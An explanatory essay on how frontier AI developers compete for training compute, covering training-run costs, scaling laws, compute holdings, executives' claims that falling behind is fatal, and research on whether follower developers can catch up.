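# Competition over training compute among frontier AI developers, and whether falling behind is fatal

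## What is training compute, and who can afford the largest training runs?

A few well-funded companies are competing for the computing power to train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is among the most capable available at the time. In late 2026, the companies that hold that position or are spending heavily to reach it are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

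Frontier AI developers each consider their rivals' spending on computing power when setting their own. Their leaders often argue that spending too little is more dangerous than spending too much, because a developer that falls behind may never recover. This argument depends on how compute improves models, how better models attract customers, and whether a lead in models or customers lasts. Judging it requires some idea of what a training run is, what one costs, and how small a share of a developer's computing bill it makes up.

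### One training run, in numbers

A language model has billions of parameters, which are numbers that determine how it predicts the next piece of a text. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. In a training run, thousands of specialized chips process a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each batch of text, the software compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed, calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and makes the adjustments. Running the finished model, whether to serve users or to do work inside the company, is called inference.

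Two numbers give a good estimate of the compute for such a run:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N should include only those.

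Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run needs 25 million chip-hours, or about six weeks on 25,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $50 million.

The operation count is fairly reliable, but the dollar figure is much less certain, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and rental prices change. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, make the same conversion for real models. They assume that ordinary training achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed and that each chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. With the chip they use, Nvidia's H800, the example would cost about $43 million to $200 million.

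### Where the rest of the compute goes

Even the higher figure covers only one successful run. Before starting it, a developer trains many smaller models to test which ideas work at larger scale, generates synthetic data (text written by existing models to train new ones), and trains some models that it never releases.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training to predict text. An important part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model must write out its attempts, so reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference and uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does.

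Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI estimated the share of research and development (R&D) spending that goes to final training runs, including post-training. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final runs of released models. Two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million, each over roughly a year.

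These estimates are very uncertain. A single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run total, and the estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Final runs also probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy. But all three companies, which differ greatly in size and business, used most of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they released.

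Developers also need compute for inference, and the amount grows with the number of users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, with R&D taking the larger share the year before. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, they used about a twentieth of its total compute. Developers therefore compete mainly over the compute budget, meaning all the capacity a developer pays for in a period. Much of that capacity can switch between experiments, training and inference, so a developer with a large budget can decide quite late how much to put into one run.

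### What more compute buys

Developers pay for bigger runs partly because they can forecast the result. A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's performance to the compute, data and size that went into it. To find one, researchers train a series of models from small to fairly large, record how badly each predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve through the points. The curve usually has roughly this shape:

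L = E + k / C^a

L is the prediction error and C is the training compute. E is the error that no amount of compute would remove, since nobody could predict text perfectly, and k and a are fitted constants. The exponent a is small; the table below uses 0.15, which is close to published fits for language models, and starts from the $50 million run.

| Training compute, relative to the example | Cost at the same prices | Removable error that remains |
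|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 100 |
| 10 | $500 million | 71 |
| 100 | $5 billion | 50 |
| 1,000 | $50 billion | 35 |

The first extra $450 million cuts removable error by 29 points. The next $4.5 billion cuts it by another 21, so each dollar removes about a fourteenth as much error as before. The error keeps falling along the whole curve, but the price of each further point rises steeply.

Larger runs can still be worth their cost. L measures how well a model predicts text, and a modest drop in L can come with a large change in what the model can do or what customers will pay for it. The scaling law doesn't predict those changes. It also assumes a fixed training method, while better methods lower L at every level of compute. Researchers account for such improvements with a measure called effective compute, in which doubling a method's efficiency counts as doubling the compute. *Future-Proofing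 Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that the efficiency of methods for training language models was doubling every eight to nine months.

Bengio and colleagues say developers are betting hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data center investment that computing power will remain important. They consider it plausible that progress will slow before 2030, for example because data or energy runs short, and equally plausible that it will speed up.

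### How large the runs and the buildings have become

In March 2024, CNAS estimated that the final training run of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, and that the full cost, including experiments, was around $100 million. The largest run with a public estimate is now the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that it took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 26 times the worked example. At the example's speed and price, it would cost $1.3 billion, though OpenAI may well have paid less because newer chips do more work per dollar.

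Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer that repeated its largest run two years later would use about one eighteenth of the compute the trend predicts. The trend is poorly documented for recent models, though. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic's absence from that list may reflect missing data more than smaller runs.

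Chips are easier to count than training runs because their sellers report revenue. Epoch AI measures all types of AI chips in H100-equivalents, based on the Nvidia chip that dominated AI in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that reaches the market each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025.

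Individual sites have grown even faster. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest in November 2026. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud computing businesses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that their capital expenditure on AI, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front. It also shows the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's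 parent), Meta and Oracle on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding AI compute faster than the world as a whole, which they cannot do indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that together they used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world tripled its own, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. Well before then, extra chips for one developer would increasingly have to come out of another's supply, unless chip production sped up a great deal.

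### Who is in the race, and where their compute comes from

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, with 90 percent ranges. Epoch counts all the compute a developer uses for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 (1.3–2.2) | Rented from several cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 (1.0–2.5) | Parent company's data centers and chips |
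| Anthropic | 1.2 (0.8–1.7) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 (0.6–1.6) | Parent company's data centers, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 (0.55–0.70) | Parent company's Colossus sites |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It rents nearly all of its hardware from companies including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and more recently Google and Amazon. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

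Anthropic also rents compute, and its bill has grown faster. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, according to the stock-market filing cited in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic blamed its operating loss that quarter mainly on compute bought under short-term contracts, which cost far more than capacity under its multi-year deals. It now plans to set up its own data centers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

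Google and Meta each own a huge stock of chips, which their AI laboratories have to share with the rest of the company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Around half of Google's capacity serves its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with internal systems such as content recommendation. Meta owned roughly a tenth, and in mid-2025 it used about half of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Meta has since shifted towards frontier AI and signed cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

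SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, now rents computing capacity to its AI competitors. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of its older Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, and it also rents capacity to Google.

The table's order does not show which developers have the best models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch's capabilities index, although Anthropic had almost certainly been well behind OpenAI in compute a year earlier.

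Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, train strong models on far smaller budgets. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run them. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. MiniMax rents all of its R&D compute from cloud companies, and Z.ai rents most of what it uses. At the prices in the worked example, one run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would have cost about nine times the $141 million that MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in the year before it went public.

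## Why do developers say that falling behind would be fatal?

The argument that a developer short of compute may never recover predates today's enormous budgets. Elon Musk made a version of it to OpenAI's founders in 2018, and executives at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since made their own. Their versions differ in meaning, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### From private emails to a stock-market filing

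At first, OpenAI's founders did not believe that compute would decide the contest. In February 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Elon Musk, then a co-chair and major donor, that large clusters of chips helped but mattered less than ideas from top people. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

By June 2017, Sutskever estimated, the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed had grown 10 to 100 times, because engineers had learned to make hundreds of chips work together on one experiment. Before then, a big cluster had let a company run many experiments side by side. He had considered this a small advantage, so he thought a university laboratory could compete with Google. In July he put OpenAI's cluster at 600 chips and that of Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, at around 100,000.

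On January 31, 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and that without immediate and dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". In December, after leaving OpenAI, he put its chance of being relevant at zero unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

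Musk was describing an OpenAI that stayed poor, but in March 2019 it announced a profit-making arm that could raise far more money than a charity. Its later success therefore does not show that he was wrong. The emails are also a selection that OpenAI published while Musk was suing it, to show that he too had once wanted a for-profit company.

Anthropic made a bolder claim to investors in 2023. In slides that TechCrunch obtained and AIwire (2023) quoted secondhand, it said it believed that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Musk had thought that enough money might still rescue a company that had fallen behind, whereas Anthropic predicted a date after which catching up would be impossible. The word "companies" suggests that Anthropic expected several leaders, but "anyone" could mean only new entrants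 or also established rivals slightly behind. The models of 2025 and 2026 now exist, so the prediction is only beginning to be tested.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, was more careful. In July 2024, an analyst on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) asked him whether the big cloud companies might soon have built too much. Pichai answered that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us here". The words "for us here" limit the claim to a company in Google's position, which can use surplus data centers in its other businesses for years. Earlier on the call he had said that rival models were converging on similar basic capabilities, so he was less concerned about Google being stuck with a worse model than about a technology that affects Search, YouTube and the cloud business all at once.

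People often credit Google co-founder Larry Page with the more extreme remark that he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. The quote is second-hand, from the investor Gavin Baker, who said on a podcast in 2024 that Page had supposedly told people this inside the company.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in a September 2025 podcast interview with the journalist Alex Heath (Zuckerberg and Heath (2025), *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was "higher on the other side". Molla, in *Zuckerberg: AI might be a bubble*, quotes him qualifying the claim, much as Pichai did, with the words "at least for a company like Meta".

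Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, reports Zuckerberg's reasoning that if superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) turns out to be possible in three years, a company that built its data centers on the assumption of five would be "out of position" for what he expects to be the most important technology of all.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues mainly that compute is scarce. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, given when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, he predicted that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand. OpenAI decides how much compute to buy by asking what its models will be able to do in 6, 12 and 18 months and how many people will want those capabilities. In a video described by Gizmodo, he complained that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch features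 and invest in research.

He came closest to a claim about winning in June 2026, at a conference covered in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. In the newsletter's paraphrase, he suggested that if models keep improving quickly and roughly in step across developers, the developer with the most compute will win in the end. Under that condition, the leading models are all about equally good, so a developer with extra compute wins by serving more customers.

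The most recent statement is in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Forlini quotes the company as depending on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", for which it competes with some of the richest companies in the world. Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build AI products and could serve their own needs first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the stronger claim in the filing that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

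A prospectus is weak evidence of what a company expects, because the company's lawyers list almost anything that could go wrong. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The risks include a dispute with the Department of War and catastrophic behavior by Anthropic's own models. A compute shortage belongs on such a list whether or not Anthropic thinks one is likely.

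### What "fatal" can mean

Taken literally, a fatal mistake makes a company run out of money and either close or sell itself to someone who can pay its bills. Developers often mean something milder, that the company survives but is no longer at the frontier. Some care most about losing influence, which would leave the company with no real say in how AI is developed, even if its finances were sound.

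| Speaker and date | Audience | Closest meaning of "fatal" |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2018 | OpenAI's other founders | Leaving the frontier, and losing influence to Google |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Private investors | Leaving the frontier for good |
| Pichai, 2024 | Alphabet's shareholders | Falling behind in a technology that affects every Google product |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | The public | Leaving the frontier |
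| Brockman, 2026 | Journalists and executives | Losing customers that OpenAI lacks the compute to serve |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Future shareholders | Leaving the frontier, with failure a possible result |

Meta could stop developing frontier models and still have its advertising business. "We're not at risk of going out of business," Zuckerberg said, according to Republic World (2025), contrasting Meta with smaller laboratories that could run out of cash if funding dried up. Lazarus reports that he named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that depend on raising more money, partly because of economic conditions they cannot control. An independent developer sells little besides its models, so if it leaves the frontier, it may be unable to pay for the compute it has already ordered.

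OpenAI's founders worried about who would have influence over AI before they had a business to protect. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Musk still wanted a counterweight to Google in February 2018, when he backed a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. He thought even Tesla had only a small chance of being one, according to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024).

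Anthropic's legal form gives it a similar motive. As a public benefit corporation, it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, has said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

This version of the argument is the hardest to test, because nobody publishes a ranking of influence. It can also justify almost any pace, because there will always be a rival whom the speaker trusts less. Brockman recognized the argument's limit in his January 2018 reply to Musk. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race.

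### The argument in four links

None of these speakers spells out the whole argument, but their remarks fit together into a chain:

1. A developer with less compute trains a weaker model.
2. A developer with a weaker model loses customers.
3. With less revenue and fewer willing investors, it can afford less compute next time.
4. The gap then becomes impossible to close.

Sutskever's emails are about the first link, and Anthropic's pitch is about the fourth. Brockman gives an argument that doesn't need the first link. A developer short of chips has to turn users away, slow its service or take chips from its researchers, so it can lose customers even if its model is as good as any competitor's.

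The first three links form a loop, but a loop does not always make a gap grow. Suppose a developer has 10 percent less compute than its rival, and each percentage point of shortfall this year leads to 1.5 points of shortfall next year. The gap grows to 15 percent, then 22.5, then about 34. If each point leads to only half a point, the gap shrinks to 5 percent and then 2.5, and the developer recovers without changing what it does.

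Whether the gap grows depends on three sensitivities multiplied together: how much a shortfall of compute weakens the model, how strongly customers react to a weaker model, and how much the lost business cuts the next compute budget. The first is low according to the scaling curve in the previous section, where a developer with 10 percent less compute has only 1.6 percent more removable error. For the gap to grow, the other two together would have to magnify that difference more than sixfold.

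If switching is easy, most customers may pick whichever model is best, even by a small margin. But a developer that loses customers can still buy chips if it has another source of money. Google and Meta can use advertising revenue, even when their models are selling badly, and investors can fund an independent company if they expect it to recover.

The fourth link holds only if the gap keeps growing until the laggard runs out of money, or if catching up becomes harder in itself, for example because the leader's AI systems do much of the research for their successors.

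The argument depends on all four steps, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each step has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, all four hold about 41 percent of the time. But a developer who doubts the argument can still have good reason to spend as though it were true.

### Why overspending can look like the better bet

Imagine that a developer must decide today whether to build a large block of computing capacity. Let p be the chance that it will turn out to need the capacity. If it builds and the need never comes, it loses O, the cost of overspending. If it holds back and the need does come, it loses U, the cost of underspending. The expected loss from building is (1 − p) × O, and the expected loss from holding back is p × U. Building is the better bet when

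(1 − p) × O < p × U, which rearranges to p > O / (O + U)

In this case, O is the $200 billion that Zuckerberg was prepared to misspend. He didn't say how much Meta would lose by missing the technology, but if the loss were $2 trillion, the threshold would be 200 / 2,200, or 9 percent. Meta should then build even if it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it won't need the capacity.

In an earlier interview quoted by Siegler, Zuckerberg said that Meta should "bet and act as if" superintelligence will be ready in two to three years, because he believes there is "a shot at that".

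The threshold is higher for a startup because overspending can destroy the company as well as waste money. The figures below are illustrative.

| Case | O | U | Build if the chance of need exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with other profits | $200 billion | $2 trillion | 9% |
| Same company, if falling behind costs it less | $200 billion | $400 billion | 33% |
| Startup that wastes $200 billion and loses a business worth another $800 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion | 33% |
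| Startup that loses everything either way | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 50% |

If there is an even chance that demand for the new capacity arrives on time, and a 41 percent chance that missing it would set off the whole chain, then the chance that the developer needs the capacity to avoid a fatal loss is about 20 percent. At those odds, the large company in the first row expects to lose $160 billion by building and $400 billion by holding back, so it should build. The startup in the third row holds the same beliefs about AI but should hold back, because it expects to lose $800 billion by building and $400 billion by holding back.

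Anthropic's position shows how large O can be for an independent company. Forlini puts its commitments for future compute and infrastructure at $542 billion or more, about eight years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that it owes this money over contracts of up to 20 years, while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, so a slump would not ruin it at once. Still, it has more reason than Google to fear overbuying, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called OpenAI's spending "YOLOing", slang for acting recklessly.

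Pichai's remark about reusing surplus data centers implies that Google's O is small. Zuckerberg's point about timing implies a lower O as well. If Meta builds for superintelligence in three years and it takes five, Meta can still use the data centers then. If $200 billion of equipment lasts five years and sits idle for the first two, roughly $80 billion is wasted, which lowers the threshold to about 4 percent.

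The formula's serious weakness is that its result depends almost entirely on U, which nobody can measure. Raising U from $2 trillion to $20 trillion lowers the threshold to 1 percent, so anyone who believes that falling behind would be catastrophic enough can justify almost any budget. The formula also treats the decision as all or nothing, but developers choose how many data centers to build, and the tenth does much less to prevent a disaster than the first. An argument for spending something, or for spending more than last year, does not by itself justify matching the biggest spender.

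### What the speakers gain by saying it

The claim helps developers raise money. When Anthropic told investors that the companies leading in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch, it was trying to raise $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, according to AIwire. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reports that the company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and expected to spend $1 billion on its next big model within 18 months. An investor who believed the prediction had a strong reason to invest before 2025.

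Brockman spoke after OpenAI had raised $122 billion, much of it for data centers. Gizmodo interpreted his video partly as an excuse for building far more than the company's revenue could pay for.

Musk understood early on that a spending figure also sends a signal to others. In 2015 Altman and Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion because the smaller sum would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", as Fortune (2024) reports. In the end Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million, and other donors gave it over $90 million. Musk's 2018 warnings also served a purpose, since he had recently tried to get control of OpenAI and was then proposing to fold it into Tesla.

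Talk of huge computing budgets also attracts staff. Zuckerberg has said that having the most compute per researcher is a big part of why people want to join Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*. A researcher who expects companies that fall behind to become irrelevant will want to work for one that spends heavily.

Saying that falling behind would be fatal also helps developers with governments, because officials who accept that it is fatal for a country are more likely to help its developers get power, land and permits. Smith (2025) reports that Zuckerberg discussed Meta's pledge to invest $600 billion in the United States and his closer relations with the Trump administration in the interview where he defended misspending. When OpenAI published Musk's emails in December 2024, it added that the United States had to remain the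 global leader in AI.

The claim may still be true. Executives who sincerely believed it would say the same things to the same audiences and would spend heavily, as these companies have. Their interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, especially on U, where a speaker can name any figure. Belief in the claim can also help make it true. If investors come to believe that laggards never recover, they will stop funding them, and the third link in the chain will hold.

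## Does a developer need as much compute as its rivals to match their models?

The first step in the argument is that a developer with less compute trains a weaker model. Scaling laws support this when a single developer changes only the size of its training run. But rivals also differ in methods, data and engineers, so ranking them by model quality could give quite a different order from ranking them by compute.

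### How much of the difference between models comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these influences. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, calculated each model's training compute as 6ND, and compared it with the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. They then fitted this equation:

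ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is zero at 50 percent and keeps rising as the score approaches 100 percent. The period effect captures improvements in method that all developers share. The developer effect captures whatever lets one company consistently get more from its compute than others, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

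With a slope of 0.79, a model that scores 50 percent would score about 56 percent with twice the compute and 69 percent with ten times as much. A model that already scores 90 percent would reach only 92 and 95 percent with the same increases. A developer with 10 percent less compute than its rival would score 49 percent when the rival scored 50.

Compute matters most in explaining how the frontier moved. The best model in the first part of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 percent. The best in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 percent and used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The remaining −1.3 arose because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's. Mertens and colleagues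 conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

That comparison covers two years and a much larger difference in compute than there is between rivals at any one time. OpenAI had about 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. If their largest training runs differed by the same ratio, the equation would predict a score of 47 percent for Anthropic where OpenAI scored 50 percent.

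Differences in efficiency can easily outweigh a gap of that size. Nvidia and Microsoft needed about one sixtieth of the compute that small developers used to reach the same score. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile. An efficiency gain that large would raise a score from 50 percent to 78 percent.

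But the 61-fold figure is a poor guide to the frontier. The advantage appears mainly in small models, and the 6ND estimate of training compute leaves out compute spent on any larger model that helped to train them. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimated advantage over small developers is around tenfold, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects, so the data cannot establish that the advantage exists.

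The study has other weaknesses:

- The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates. The one for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than four times Our World in Data's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year and a half later. If it is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1. Compute remained the largest contributor when the researchers dropped these estimates.
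- The slope was only 0.47 for the 61 largest models from major developers. At that slope, ten times the compute lifts a score from 50 percent to 61.
- Many of the 809 models are not separate training runs. The researchers traced 770 models on their main source's leaderboard to 211 base models, which other people had then adapted.
- The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. Adding back the ten that the researchers had excluded made frontier progress depend somewhat less on compute.

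When the analysis was repeated on a mathematics benchmark, compute again explained about three quarters of frontier performance, but the spread in efficiency among one developer's models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

### Why a lead in compute could be worth less over time

Thompson had earlier co-written *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), which presents a theory in which even a vast advantage in compute eventually stops mattering. It compares two hypothetical developers that each start by spending $1,000 on a training run. The leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year, while the "meek" developer keeps spending $1,000. Each year, both also get hardware that does 1.4 times as much work per dollar and methods that are 2.8 times as efficient. The leader's effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year and the follower's about fourfold.

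The researchers put both developers into a published scaling law:

L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

The table shows only the removable error, the part above 1.7.

| Years since the start | Leader's budget | Leader's removable error | Follower's removable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | less than 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

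The gap is widest after a little more than three years. It then narrows because the leader has little error left to remove, while the follower still has plenty. The same thing happens on any test with a maximum score, because the leader gets close to 100 percent first and can then improve only slightly as the follower catches up.

By year 20 the leader would be spending roughly what the whole world produces in a year, so its budget has to stop growing long before then. That hardly affects the result, because by that stage extra spending removes very little error. The assumption about methods matters more, because the follower catches up only if it gets every improvement as soon as the leader does. A leader that kept its best methods secret would slow the follower down.

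Gundlach and colleagues also assume that both models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether the gap would close if developers trained on synthetic data or used reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that the text does not contain. In their data on real models, cheap models quickly approached the best scores on MMLU-Pro, but a comparison of models by size was inconclusive.

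The follower keeps falling further behind in time even as the gap in error closes. After ten years it has the effective compute the leader had after five, and after twenty years it is almost ten years behind. Real followers have stayed within a year of the leaders, so they must be expanding their budgets or learning from the leaders in ways this theory leaves out.

### Measures on which the gap keeps growing

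In July 2026, the same three researchers and two new colleagues proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, provided that both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which increases by only 0.7 when compute grows from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP.

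Two measures of the same skill can give opposite results. Suppose a task has many steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If a model gets a fraction ε of steps wrong, the longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps.

| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done correctly, today | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task, today | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
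| Steps done correctly, after both cut errors tenfold | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.09 points |
| Longest task, after both cut errors tenfold | 693 steps | 6,931 steps | 6,238 steps |

The two models are becoming indistinguishable in accuracy per step, but the gap in how long a job they can handle has grown tenfold. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Fogelson and colleagues extended METR's trend to a hypothetical follower. The follower eventually caught up on tasks of each fixed length they plotted, up to four hours, but it fell further and further behind on the longest task it could do.

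Neither measure is right for every purpose. A company that needs short documents summarized will eventually have no reason to pay for the best model, but one that wants a model to do a month of programming may always want the best available. In a contest that rewards only the best model, even a tiny lead can win the whole prize, so the runner-up can take little reassurance from the convergence theorem.

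### How followers catch up

Followers can copy published methods. DeepSeek described how it built a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the training compute estimated by 6ND about eighteenfold. It also needed less hardware because it did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers. But a leader can use the same methods on many more chips, so *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) goes too far when it argues from cases like DeepSeek's that large training runs give no lasting advantage.

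Waiting also makes it cheaper to match a rival's model. At the rates of improvement Gundlach and colleagues assume, the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls almost fourfold a year, so a follower could match a $1.3 billion run two years later for about $85 million.

A developer can avoid most of that expense by downloading a finished open-weight model and paying only for further training. The many adapted models in Mertens and colleagues' data were made this way.

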